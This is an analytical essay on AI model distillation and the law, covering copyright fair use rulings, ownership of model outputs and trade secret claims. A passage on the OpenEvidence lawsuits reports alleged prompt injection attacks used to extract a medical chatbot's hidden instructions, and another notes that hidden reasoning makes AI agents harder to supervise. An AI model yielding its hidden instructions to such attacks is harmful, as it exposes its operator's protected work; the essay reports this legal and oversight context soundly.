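Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract "10 to 100 times" fewer reasoning tokens because of these measures, a reduction of about 90% to 99%. In OpenAI's tests of its own models, automated attackers recovered protected reasoning from GPT-6 Astra in 54.0% of attempts and from GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.2%. Both results cover only the methods that the companies know about, because a developer can't count extractions it doesn't notice.

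If the reduction is real, it should soon provide a better test of the agencies' claim than anything in their advisory. Chinese laboratories that depend on distillation should fall further behind with the models they train after October 2026, unless they switch to a less protected teacher model.

Hidden reasoning also makes a model harder to supervise. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them. When an AI agent works on its own, a mistake often shows up first in its reasoning, perhaps before the agent deletes something important. The developer's summary may be enough to catch the mistake, but the customer has to trust it.

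Some researchers would leave the reasoning visible but make it less useful for training a student model. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) rewrite traces so that student models learn less from them, or so that the traces carry a watermark. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026) also alter traces to hinder distillation, and try to keep them useful to customers.

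NSA, CISA and FBI similarly recommend that developers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. A researcher who sends thousands of similar questions for a legitimate study can look a lot like a distiller, and if given altered answers would publish results about a model that no ordinary customer uses. Unlike a user whom Anthropic bans by mistake, the researcher would not know there was anything to appeal. In June 2026, Anthropic apologised for putting invisible safeguards on Fable 5 and told users that "you should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

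## Can a company train on others' work and forbid training on its own?

Anthropic thinks a laboratory should get its permission before training on Claude's answers. Many of the people whose books and articles were used to train Claude think Anthropic should have got their permission first. Their demand would apply to anyone who trains on their work, so they have a claim against the developers and, less directly, against whoever distils the developers' models.

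### The authors' case

Training on a novel requires making a complete copy of it, and copyright exists to let authors decide who may copy their work. Developers usually neither told authors nor paid them, then sold the products they built. Developers also knew that books were valuable. Meta discussed paying publishers for licences before it took books from pirate libraries. Some publishers already sell AI companies access to paywalled and up-to-date material, so developers can't easily argue that good text has no market value.

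Authors can also argue that training harms them. A model trained on thousands of romance novels can write new ones far faster than any novelist. If readers buy those instead, the novelists lose income to a product made partly from their own work, and fewer people will find it worthwhile to write new books. This argument applies even if the model never reproduces any of their sentences. It is strongest for genre fiction, practical guides and routine news, and weaker for a famous novelist whose readers want that novelist in particular.

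### How fair use works

Developers answer that US law allows this copying as fair use. Congress listed four factors for courts to weigh:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the work (creative works get more protection than factual ones)
3. how much of the work the copier took
4. the effect on the market for the work, or on its value

Judges weigh the factors together, without a formula. A critic who quotes two paragraphs to attack a novel takes little and has a different purpose from the novelist. The review may reduce the novel's sales, but that loss doesn't count because people don't read the review as a substitute for the novel. Someone who photocopies the novel and sells the copies would lose on nearly every factor.

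Courts call a use "transformative" if it has a new purpose or adds something new, and this often decides the case. In 2015 the federal appeals court in New York let Google scan whole books because people could search them but see only snippets. In a 2023 case about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince, the Supreme Court stressed that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. AI developers rely on both points, since they copy entire works but don't usually show them to anyone.

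Fair use answers only a claim of copyright infringement. It doesn't excuse a broken promise or a stolen credit card.

### Bartz and Kadrey

Two judges in San Francisco ruled on AI training within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the books used to train Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

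Judge William Alsup considered these acts separately. He held that training on the books was fair use and called it "spectacularly" transformative. He compared the authors' fear of competing books to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. He also held that scanning the purchased books was fair use, because Anthropic had only replaced paper copies with digital ones. But he ruled that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use.

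The ruling left Anthropic facing a class action over about 482,000 pirated books. Courts can award between $750 and $150,000 for each work, so damages could have ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and a judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. The payment is about 1% of the money Anthropic had raised by October.

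Anthropic paid for pirating the books, not for training on them. On Alsup's reasoning, it could have trained on them lawfully after buying one copy of each, perhaps second-hand, in which case most of the authors would have got nothing.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued over the Llama models. They argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but nobody got it to produce more than about fifty words from any one book. They also claimed lost licence fees, which Judge Vince Chhabria rejected as circular because Meta would owe a fee only if it needed permission.

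Chhabria ruled for Meta, though he plainly thought that other authors could win. He described a third argument, market dilution, in which a model floods the market with works that compete with the originals without copying them. He thought that dilution would generally require developers to pay for the works they train on, but the authors had barely raised it. He was unconvinced by Alsup's comparison of training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, because a model lets one person generate countless competing books. His ruling affects only the rights of the thirteen authors who sued, and his remarks on dilution don't bind other courts.

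### The ROSS ruling

The first US appeals court to decide an AI training case ruled against the company that did the training. Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service, puts short headnotes above each court opinion. Its editors write them, choosing which points of law matter and how to express them. The opinions are public, and anyone may copy them.

ROSS, a start-up, wanted lawyers to be able to ask a question in ordinary language and get back relevant passages from about ten million court opinions. It hired a contractor to write roughly 25,000 training memos, each with a question and four to six passages graded from great to irrelevant. The writers based the questions on thousands of Westlaw headnotes, and the passages graded great were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to the same headnote as the question.

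ROSS had in effect trained its program on the judgement of Westlaw's editors, much as a distiller trains a student model on a teacher model. Thomson Reuters was in a similar position to Anthropic, because it had added private work to public text and a rival wanted to use that work.

The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, first refused to decide fair use without a jury and then changed his mind, as Sag recounts in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025). Bibas held that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit agreed on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves, writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

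ROSS argued that its customers never saw a headnote, only passages from public opinions. The court accepted that training was arguably a slightly different use but focused on its purpose. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find law, and ROSS used them to build a tool for the same purpose, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". Seikouri's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, a commentary on the ruling, also quotes the court's reply to the argument that ROSS needed to copy: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." ROSS could have written its own questions from the free opinions.

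The fourth factor was the easiest to decide. ROSS advertised itself as a competitor to Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped it would replace Westlaw, and some law firms did switch.

| Factor | *Bartz* (training only) | *Kadrey* | *ROSS* (appeal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Favours Anthropic | Favours Meta | Favours Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Favours the authors | Favours the authors | Slightly favours ROSS |
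| Amount taken | Favours Anthropic | Favours Meta | Favours Thomson Reuters |
| Effect on the market | Favours Anthropic | Favours Meta, on the evidence offered | Favours Thomson Reuters |

Chatbot developers should worry most about the third row. Bibas had found for ROSS on that factor because no headnote reached the public, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Developers make the same argument about training on whole books. The appeals court instead asked whether ROSS had taken more than it needed.

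Montgomery-Reeves set generative AI apart, noting that ROSS's program wrote nothing of its own. Rights-holders and their critics disagree about how much that protects OpenAI or Anthropic. Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) gives the rights-holders' view. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't cover wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The objection has some force because a headnote has to state a point of law briefly and accurately, but it wouldn't help anyone who trained on novels.

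The court's focus on ultimate purpose probably matters more than whether an AI system is labeled generative. Someone who asks a chatbot what happened at yesterday's hearing is using it in place of a newspaper, but someone who asks it to fix a spreadsheet formula isn't using it in place of a memoir it was trained on. If other courts follow *ROSS*, newspapers have a better case than memoirists.

### The New York cases and the Justice Department

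The New York Times, other newspapers and book authors are suing OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing the cases together. By September 2026 the cases had reached the summary judgment phase, in which a judge decides whatever doesn't need a trial, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright suits. They were still pending in November. *ROSS* doesn't bind Stein, because he has to follow the court that decided the Google Books case.

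The Times alleges that people can get ChatGPT to produce portions of its articles, whereas the plaintiffs in *Bartz* complained only about what went into the model. If Stein treats training and output as one use, evidence of such output could weaken OpenAI's defence of the training.

The Justice Department argued against that in its *Statement of Interest of the United States*, filed on 1 September 2026. The government isn't a party, but it may file such statements in any lawsuit. Its lawyers told Stein that training on written works is fair use and that he should judge outputs separately. They argued that the purposes differ in kind, because a developer copies an article to build a model, while the newspaper published it to inform readers.

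They also attacked market dilution. As a teenager, the writer Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. On Chhabria's reasoning, the department argued, she would have owed Hemingway money whenever she published something. The argument works well for a single learner, but it doesn't address Chhabria's point about scale, because Didion could write only so many books.

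The department's policy argument is that requiring licences for training could harm competition. Only the largest technology companies might be able to afford them, which would leave the public with an "oligopoly on LLM training". American companies would also lose ground to foreign rivals that don't consistently respect US intellectual property.

Sag, a law professor who has long argued for fair use in such cases, mostly agrees. In a commentary on the filing, Sag adds that licensing "won't scale into the billions" of works that a frontier model needs. Books are a partial exception. The Bartz settlement required a list of hundreds of thousands of them and a way to pay for each, which would be much harder to do for forum posts.

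Sag thinks the department separated training from output too sharply. Suppose a developer trained a model only on the Harry Potter novels, and it reliably generated new stories that closely copied their characters and plots. A judge could hardly ignore those stories when deciding whether the training was fair. Stein is free to ignore the department's filing. ROSS had also told the Third Circuit about it, and Thomson Reuters replied that it didn't help ROSS's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The court ruled against ROSS four weeks after the department filed.

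A week after the filing, the NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory accusing Chinese companies of "malicious" distillation. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, argues that the US government contradicts itself by calling it fair use when American laboratories train on the world's writing and an attack when Chinese laboratories train on the outputs of American models.

The two documents don't strictly conflict. The department's lawyers discussed only copyright at the training stage, not how a developer got its text. The agencies made no copyright claim. They accepted distillation as a legitimate technique but objected to evading regional restrictions, breaching terms of use and working through a grey market of resellers.

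The reasons behind them are harder to reconcile. The Justice Department warns that licence fees would leave model-building to a few rich companies, yet a working ban on distillation would have a similar effect. Its lawyers also argue that competition counts as harm to the Times only if a model reproduces the newspaper's protected expression. But the agencies complain that distillation lets Chinese companies develop models faster and at lower cost, which is the kind of general competitive harm the lawyers say doesn't count for the Times. The government consistently helps American AI companies without applying a consistent principle about who may learn from whom.

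### The charge against the developers

Willems (2025), in *The Fair Use Paradox*, makes a similar charge against the companies. The better they argue that training is fair use, Willems writes, the more they weaken their position against distillation. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Anyone with access to a work may learn from it without asking its maker, as long as they don't reproduce it.
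2. A distiller learns from a model's answers, and the student doesn't normally reproduce them.
3. A distiller therefore doesn't need the developer's permission.

Developers rely on the first step when authors sue them. They can hardly deny the second, which describes their own models equally well.

They reply that a customer who accepts the terms agrees to give up this freedom. Anthropic bases its accusation on fraudulent accounts and broken terms, and IAPS treats breaking a provider's terms as part of what distinguishes an attack from legitimate use. In War on the Rocks (2026), Fedasiuk describes breaching a user agreement as usually a civil matter and criticizes schemes built on fabricated identities more harshly.

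This is a sound answer to the argument as stated, because a promise limits what the first step allows. Relying on a promise also limits what the developers can object to. A laboratory that trains on Claude's answers from a public web page has made no such promise, and by the developers' own reasoning about books and newspapers, it is free to do so.

The reply is also awkward for Anthropic, which once built a library of pirated books. In *Bartz*, Alsup separated training on a work from how a company obtained it, and Anthropic now makes the same distinction when it complains about distillers. By that standard, its library was wrong for the same kind of reason as DeepSeek's false accounts. Unlike the accused laboratories, Anthropic has since paid for the pirated books, but only after the authors sued.

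The charge applies directly to xAI. The agencies count its Grok models among the targets of distillation, but xAI has itself distilled OpenAI's models.

### Publishers have terms too

Authors and publishers can reply that they also set conditions. In August 2023 the New York Times changed its terms of service to forbid training AI on its articles. Many other sites restrict crawlers through their terms or a robots.txt file.

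Publishers and website owners say that developers have ignored these conditions. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's crawlers had visited its site more than 100,000 times after the company said they had stopped, in breach of Reddit's user agreement. Anthropic disputes this. Reddit's complaint is much like Anthropic's own complaint about DeepSeek, since both describe automated access that breached terms of use and led to a rival product.

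The law treats the two situations differently. A Claude customer accepts the terms when opening an account, whereas the operator of a crawler that fetches a public page usually hasn't agreed to anything, and courts are often unwilling to enforce terms that are only linked at the bottom of a page. Robots.txt files carry even less legal weight. In late 2025, Judge Stein dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had unlawfully bypassed its robots.txt file, reasoning that the file states the site's wishes but doesn't block access.

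Developers also point out that much of their text came from sites that had no restrictions at the time, and OpenAI and Anthropic say their crawlers now obey robots.txt. But few people who posted on a forum in 2015 could have objected to a use they had never heard of. Blocking crawlers from a site today also has no effect on models already trained on its text.

If Anthropic published a million of Claude's answers on an open website, with a notice forbidding anyone to train on them, and a rival copied them all, the notice would probably not bind the rival under the argument that developers make about newspapers. Anthropic's advantage is that it sells answers from behind a login page. A newspaper can put up a login page too, but it loses readers by doing so, and a novelist whose book is in every shop can't. The developers' stronger legal position comes from how they deliver their product, which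 has little bearing on who has the better claim to decide whether their work is used for training.

### Would *ROSS* count against a distiller?

Before a court considers fair use, a developer suing a distiller for copyright infringement needs a copyright that the distiller has infringed, and a model's outputs may have no copyright owner. Westlaw's headnotes qualified for copyright because human editors made choices about them. *License to Distill*, an analysis by the investment firm Variant, concludes that a copyright suit by Anthropic would probably fail for a similar reason, and that the distiller would also plead fair use. The developer could cite *ROSS* against that defense, since a student model competes with its teacher even more directly than ROSS competed with Westlaw.

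If a court did find an owner, *ROSS* would weaken the distiller's fair use defense. Claude answers people's questions, and a student trained on Claude's answers does the same, so their ultimate purpose looks identical. The distiller could have paid people to write its training data, and the ease of using Claude's answers instead would not excuse the copying. The student may also take Claude's customers. The distiller's false accounts would count slightly against it too. ROSS tried to get into Westlaw with the credentials of a law firm that had invested in it, after learning that this violated Westlaw's terms, and one employee posed as a solo practitioner. The court said this counted against ROSS, to whatever extent good faith still matters in fair use.

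The distiller could take most of its defense from the developers' own briefs. It could argue that its student model, unlike ROSS's program, writes new text, and that the model learned patterns from the answers and doesn't republish them. The Justice Department's distinction between building a model and informing a reader would also seem to cover a company that copies Claude's answers to build a model.

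To defeat these arguments, Anthropic would have to persuade a court that training a competing product isn't transformative, or that competition counts as harm even when the student model copies no wording. The New York Times could use either argument against AI developers. Willems's paradox is therefore a legal problem here, and it gives developers a good reason, besides the doubts about ownership, to rely on contracts rather than copyright.

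### The moral charge

Legally, the charge of inconsistency works only against a developer that claims copyright in its outputs. It fails against a developer that sues for breach of contract or reports a fraud, because fair use is not a defence to either.

The moral charge is that developers say learning from a work doesn't need its maker's consent when novelists object to training, but treat the maker's refusal as decisive when a rival learns from Claude. The customer's promise not to train a rival model explains part of the difference, but the developer demands that promise in exchange for access, and most writers never had the chance to demand anything.

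A better reply for developers is that their models depend far less on any one source than a distilled model does. A novel of 100,000 words would be about one part in 110 million of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3, and the model would hardly change without it. A laboratory that distils Claude on the scale alleged against Alibaba depends heavily on one company. This distinguishes Anthropic from any single novelist, but much less from writers as a group, since the models could not exist without their work.

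The moral charge therefore stands, but it doesn't excuse a distiller who used stolen cards or oblige the developers to let everyone train on their outputs. They could answer it just as well by respecting writers' refusals and paying for what they take, as they want distillers to do. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement did this only partly, because the company paid over where it got the books and has not conceded that it owed the authors anything for training on their work.

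## Who owns a model's outputs and abilities?

A developer that accuses a rival of theft through distillation assumes that it owned its model's answers and the abilities the rival took through them. No branch of law protects an ability as such. Copyright covers expression, patents cover inventions and trade secret law covers information that its owner keeps secret, so the developer has to fit its complaint into one of these.

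### Copyright in the answers

Under US copyright law, only a human can be an author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, challenged this rule by applying to register a picture made by software he called the Creativity Machine and listing the software as the author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal judge upheld the refusal in 2023. The appeals court in Washington agreed in March 2025, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Its judges noted that much of the statute makes sense only if authors are people. For example, copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, and heirs can inherit it.

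Thaler hadn't argued in time that he was the author himself, so the case didn't settle how much a person has to contribute. In January 2025, the Copyright Office concluded in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* that prompts alone generally give a user too little control to count as the author. Its earlier guidance gave the example of someone who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user chooses the subject, but the model determines the rhymes and the words. People can still own what they add, such as their own text, later edits or a creative arrangement. For the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the Office registered the text and the arrangement of the pages, but not the pictures, which came from an image generator.

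Henderson and Lemley conclude that if anyone owns a copyright in an output, it is probably the user rather than the developer. In distillation, the user is the distiller. Giving more legal credit for writing good prompts would therefore strengthen DeepSeek's claim to Claude's answers and weaken Anthropic's.

This is one reason why developers give up their rights in outputs so readily. They lose almost nothing by doing so, and few companies would buy a coding assistant if its maker might own the code. But according to Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, a provider can't easily hand over answers and then sue the customer for having them. Anthropic avoids that problem by assigning its rights only to customers who comply with its terms, but this condition doesn't create any rights for it to keep.

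Some outputs have a human owner. When a novelist asks Claude to polish a chapter, most of the words in the edited version may be the novelist's own. If a laboratory bought a transcript of that conversation from a reseller and trained a model on it, the novelist would have a copyright claim (subject to fair use in the US), but Anthropic would not.

The answer may differ abroad, though Monash Lens reports that most copyright offices also require a human author. British law is an exception, protecting computer-generated works for fifty years and treating whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author. In a 2006 case about a pool video game, an English judge held that the designer, not the player, had arranged the images on the screen. A developer could argue that its role is similar to the designer's, but the British government has consulted on abolishing the rule. In China, where most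 of the accused laboratories are, the Beijing Internet Court ruled in 2023 that a man who had refined his prompts and settings owned the resulting picture, and that the developer of the image model was not its author.

### Copyright in the weights, and patents

Copyright in a model's weights would help against someone who leaked or stole the file, but a distiller never copies it. Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects weights at all. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but software sets the billions of individual values. Henderson and Lemley compare the engineers' role to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, which is how the Copyright Office describes prompting. The weights are also functional, and US copyright doesn't extend to procedures or methods of operation.

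Compiled software is the best counterexample, since copyright protects it even though it consists of unreadable ones and zeros. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote an earlier version of the weights. A developer could instead describe the weights as a compilation of its training data, but it doesn't own most of that data, and the argument would help the authors who are suing it, some of whom argue that the weights contain their books. When the weights of Meta's Llama model leaked in 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites that hosted them, then gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the notices.

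The software that runs a model probably qualifies for copyright, but a distiller uses its own.

Patent infringement doesn't require copying, so a developer could patent a training method and sue anyone who used it. But the developer would have to publish the method first, and Sokhansanj notes that distilling a model doesn't by itself use a patented method.

### What counts as a trade secret

Trade secret law is the only kind of property law that gives developers much hope. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act covers information that is valuable because it is secret, if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. The owner must also show that someone acquired the information by improper means, or used it when they knew or had reason to know that it had been acquired that way. The Act's definition of improper means includes theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty to maintain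 secrecy, and espionage, but expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent discovery.

In 2023 the law professor Camilla Hrdy asked a panel at a trade secret conference whether anyone could reverse engineer ChatGPT, and several panellists laughed. She described the exchange in a post for Rutgers, written shortly after OpenAI's first accusations against DeepSeek made the question urgent.

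Claude's weights meet this test, but the answers that Anthropic sells to any subscriber don't. Anthropic would therefore have to argue that the answers gave the distiller access to something else that is secret. Tishler describes one proposal that treats everything the model has learned, taken together, as the secret and emphasizes that the developer allows only controlled access to it. On this view, a distiller differs from someone who buys a machine and takes it apart, because Anthropic never sold the model. The obvious reply is that working out how a product behaves by using it is reverse engineering. A distiller doesn't learn the weights, and trade secret law has never given a company exclusive rights to an ability such as programming.

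### *Compulife*

The best precedent for developers comes from a dispute between sellers of life insurance quotes that twice reached the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. According to *Compulife Software Inc. v. Moses Newman* (2020), Compulife sold insurance agents access to a database of premiums, which it maintained with a secret method. It also ran a free website where anyone could enter details such as age, sex and smoking habits and get quotes.

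A group of competitors hired a hacker. The hacker's bot requested a quote from the website for every possible combination of details in two postcodes, one in New York and one in Florida. It collected more than 43 million quotes in four days, which would have taken people thousands of hours. The competitors then used the quotes on their own websites.

The trial judge ruled for the competitors because anyone could look up any of the quotes. The appeals court sent the case back. It accepted that no single quote was a secret, but the trial judge had found that the database was a secret, and the court reasoned that taking enough quotes must at some point amount to taking the database. Compulife had implicitly let the public collect as many quotes as a human could, but a bot could collect far more. The court compared the bot to photographers who photographed a DuPont chemical plant from a plane.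 They broke no aviation rule, but an appeals court held in 1970 that their method was improper.

The 2020 ruling left open whether the bot had taken enough and whether its methods were improper. A second judge decided both points against the competitors and awarded Compulife about $184,000 in compensation and twice that in punitive damages. The Eleventh Circuit upheld that result in *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman* (2024).

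Tishler thinks a court could easily extend this reasoning to distillation. Any customer can get any single answer from Claude, just as any visitor could get a quote in *Compulife*, but the distiller's software collects answers on a scale no person could match. Sokhansanj thinks *Compulife* marks the outer limit of trade secret law and doesn't seem to apply to distillation, because that case involved records from a proprietary database and copied software code.

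| | *Compulife* | Distilling a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | A database of insurance rates | Weights, or everything the model has learned |
| What the software collects | Quotes drawn from the database | Answers the model composes |
| Scale | 3 million to 43.5 million quotes | 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first count |
| Automated access | Not offered on the free site | Sold through an API |
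| Terms of use | None on the site at the time | Forbid training a rival |
| Deception | A misleading email; requests copied from Compulife's code | False identities and stolen cards, by Anthropic's account |
| Reverse engineering | Defendants didn't argue it | Would be the main defence |

Sokhansanj's argument is stronger for ordinary answers. The bot in the Compulife case could list every combination of age, sex and smoking status, so the competitors got a literal copy of part of the database. Nobody can list every question a person might ask Claude, so a student model has to produce its own answers to new questions, with different weights.

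The court's point about human speed is also much weaker here, because Anthropic sells machine-speed access to anyone who pays for the API. Anthropic's first tally averages about 670 exchanges per account, which one busy programmer could manage. That explains why the distillers used so many accounts, but it also means that a developer would have to rely more on the distillers' concealment than on the volume of exchanges.

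The 2024 *Compulife* opinion seems narrower than the one from 2020. The judges wrote that scraping "may be perfectly legitimate" and that much of the modern internet depends on it. They faulted these competitors for copying the order of Compulife's code to make their requests work. The competitors never argued that they had reverse engineered anything, so the court did not rule on that defence, which is a distiller's main one.

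Part of the 2024 opinion could help developers a good deal. Although nobody knew what share of the database the bot had taken, the judges were willing to infer that it was enough, because Compulife's sales had fallen while its quotes kept appearing on the competitors' sites. A developer that lost customers to a distilled rival could ask a court to infer in the same way that the rival had taken enough of its model's abilities, but developers have not yet publicly shown such losses.

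### Hidden reasoning is a better secret

Sokhansanj accepts that the trade secret case would be different if distillers could get full non-public reasoning chains or the probabilities behind each token. Anthropic now reports that two laboratories recovered Claude's actual reasoning traces, which strengthens the trade secret claim by his own argument.

Hidden reasoning traces fit the statutory definition of a trade secret much better than answers do, because developers protect them and student models learn more from them than from summaries. A distiller could point out that this protection often failed, even in OpenAI's own tests. But the Eleventh Circuit held in 2020 that precautions need only be reasonable, and that they can meet this standard even if a defendant got around them.

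The secrecy argument doesn't cover reasoning that Claude reconstructs at a customer's request, because that is an ordinary output. It also doesn't cover reasoning traces that a developer showed to every customer, as Google once did with Gemini, because those weren't secret.

### Broken terms and false names

Tishler calls it an open question whether breaking the terms of use turns reverse engineering into misappropriation. *Compulife* doesn't settle it, because the company added a user agreement to its website only after the scraping, according to Proskauer's *Court Rules That Scraping of Public Data by Competitor Constitutes Trade Secret* (2024). Developers have some support from software cases mentioned in the abstract of Hrdy's *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI*, in which courts treated scraping a trade secret as improper, especially where the terms forbade it.

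Legal Layer argues that a knowing breach should defeat the reverse engineering defence, because the freedom to reverse engineer belongs to someone who owns a product outright, whereas an API customer only has permission to use a service on stated conditions. Legal Layer also takes seriously the objection that Congress deliberately left reverse engineering out of the definition of improper means. According to this objection, letting any company reverse that choice with a line in its terms would allow private contracts to override a federal statute.

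The objection seems stronger, mainly because the Act refers to breach of a duty "to maintain secrecy". Anthropic's customers agree not to build a rival with Claude's answers, but Anthropic doesn't ask them to keep the answers secret. Someone who opens an account honestly, pays and then distils Claude has broken that agreement, but it is hard to say they broke a duty of secrecy. The case would be different for a customer who had signed a confidentiality agreement to test an unreleased model.

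Using a false identity puts a distiller in a much worse position, because the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means. In *Compulife*, one competitor had also obtained software by emailing the company as if he worked with its licensed customers, and the court thought that this could well count. So the laboratories that Anthropic accuses of using fake accounts are more exposed than a start-up that distilled under its own name. But even for them, improper means aren't enough unless what they acquired was a trade secret, just as someone who subscribes to a newspaper under a false name hasn't taken a trade secret.

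### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

The closest cases to distillation so far come from OpenEvidence, which runs a medical chatbot. It gave the public two free questions a week and gave unlimited use to doctors who proved they held a licence.

In February 2025, OpenEvidence sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical. It alleged that Pathway had used stolen credentials and dozens of prompt injection attacks to build a "copycat" platform. Prompt injection attacks are inputs designed to make a model do what its developer has tried to prevent, such as revealing its hidden instructions. In June, OpenEvidence sued two more competitors, Doximity and Veracity Health. According to iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs Vera Health*, OpenEvidence alleged that Veracity tried more than 600 times to gain access by impersonating healthcare professionals, and used what it extracted to develop a rival product. iatroX competes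 in the same market, but it reports these as allegations that no court has tested.

Neither the Veracity case nor the Pathway case produced a ruling on trade secrets. Veracity settled in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). OpenEvidence had dropped the Pathway suit a week earlier because Doximity had bought Pathway, and planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity.

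In one of the three suits, the defendants argued that a chatbot's hidden instructions can't be secret if any member of the public can get them by asking. According to Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models Amid Prompt-Injection, Model Extraction*, OpenEvidence responded by dropping its property claims, for trade secrets and copyright, but kept its claim for breach of contract. Companies narrow their lawsuits for all sorts of reasons, so the defendants' argument may not fully explain the choice. Hidden instructions are easier to define as a secret than a model's general abilities, because they are a specific text that the company wrote and didn't publish.

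### Building on a distilled model without knowing it

Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model, builds a product on it, and later learns that the model's developer had distilled Claude. The start-up never accepted Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic has no copyright to enforce. The remaining risk is trade secret law, which can make people liable for using a secret when they had reason to know that someone else obtained it improperly.

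Tishler points out that lawyers designed that rule for secrets that pass from one identifiable person or company to another. It isn't obvious how it applies to weights that anyone can download from Hugging Face. Legal Layer warns that "we just downloaded the weights" won't be a sufficient answer. It also admits that when a laboratory has trained on a publicly posted dataset, it would be extremely hard to prove that the laboratory had reason to know where the data came from.

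Public accusations make the start-up's position slightly worse. A company that adopted a DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax model after Anthropic accused all three can't easily claim it never heard of the problem. But an accusation from a competitor isn't proof. To be liable, the start-up would also need reason to know that what the laboratory took was a trade secret, and no court has decided whether it was. A ruling against the start-up would also expose many others, including American developers such as NVIDIA that have distilled Chinese open-weight models.

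Legal Layer suggests asking suppliers to guarantee that they trained a model without breaking anyone's terms, and to cover the cost if they broke them. It concedes that the guarantee's value depends on the supplier's honesty and ability to pay. People who download free weights usually get no such guarantee.

### Europe

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 also treats reverse engineering as lawful. People may acquire information by observing, studying, taking apart or testing a product that is available to the public or that they lawfully possess, provided they are under no "legally valid duty" to limit what they acquire. A contract can impose such a duty, but only if it is valid.

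The condition about a duty seems to apply to products in someone's possession, not to products available to the public, so a distiller could argue that it doesn't cover a chatbot anyone can sign up for. The directive's preamble favours the developers, though, because it describes reverse engineering as lawful "except when otherwise contractually agreed". The directive may also be stricter than US law on people who did not acquire the secret themselves. It prohibits selling goods that benefit significantly from an unlawfully acquired secret if the seller knew or should have known this, although it isn't clear that a model counts as goods.

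Europe also gives database makers a property right with no US equivalent. A maker who invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents can stop others from extracting a substantial part of them for fifteen years. The right covers collections like Compulife's insurance rates but not language models, because a model's weights aren't separate items that a user can look up one at a time.

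A developer could try claiming the EU database right in a stored archive of its model's answers. But the EU's highest court ruled in 2004, in a case about horse-racing fixtures, that the right protects investment in finding and collecting existing data, not in creating data. Only makers based in the EU get the right, so Anthropic or OpenAI would have to claim it through a European company that had made the investment.

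Legal Layer adds that EU copyright law lets rights-holders opt out of text and data mining, and that developers may already have opted out. An opt-out would stop a distiller only if the developer had a copyright or database right in the model's answers.

### What developers still own

Developers have their strongest claims over what they keep private. Model weights, training code, the mixture of training data and the methods that engineers worked out by trial and error are all trade secrets as long as the company protects them. If a thief copied Claude's weights, or an employee sold them, Anthropic would have a straightforward case. It would not have a case against a rival that found the same methods independently. A company that publishes its weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-oss-20b, can't claim them as a secret afterwards.

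Distillation can involve these secrets. Tishler imagines an engineer who leaves a laboratory knowing which prompts best draw out its model's distinctive abilities and uses that knowledge to run a competitor's distillation. Each prompt might be harmless by itself, but the method of choosing them could be the former employer's secret.

Training data is more contested, because governments want to know what is in it. xAI sued California in December 2025 over a law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data, arguing that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). If courts accept that argument, people may be unable to find out whether a model was trained on their writing, because the developer could keep its sources secret.

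Owners of unreleased material also have to show that someone misappropriated it. xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its employees and encouraging them to steal source code, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case for the second time, holding that a company doesn't encourage theft merely by asking a new employee about past work.

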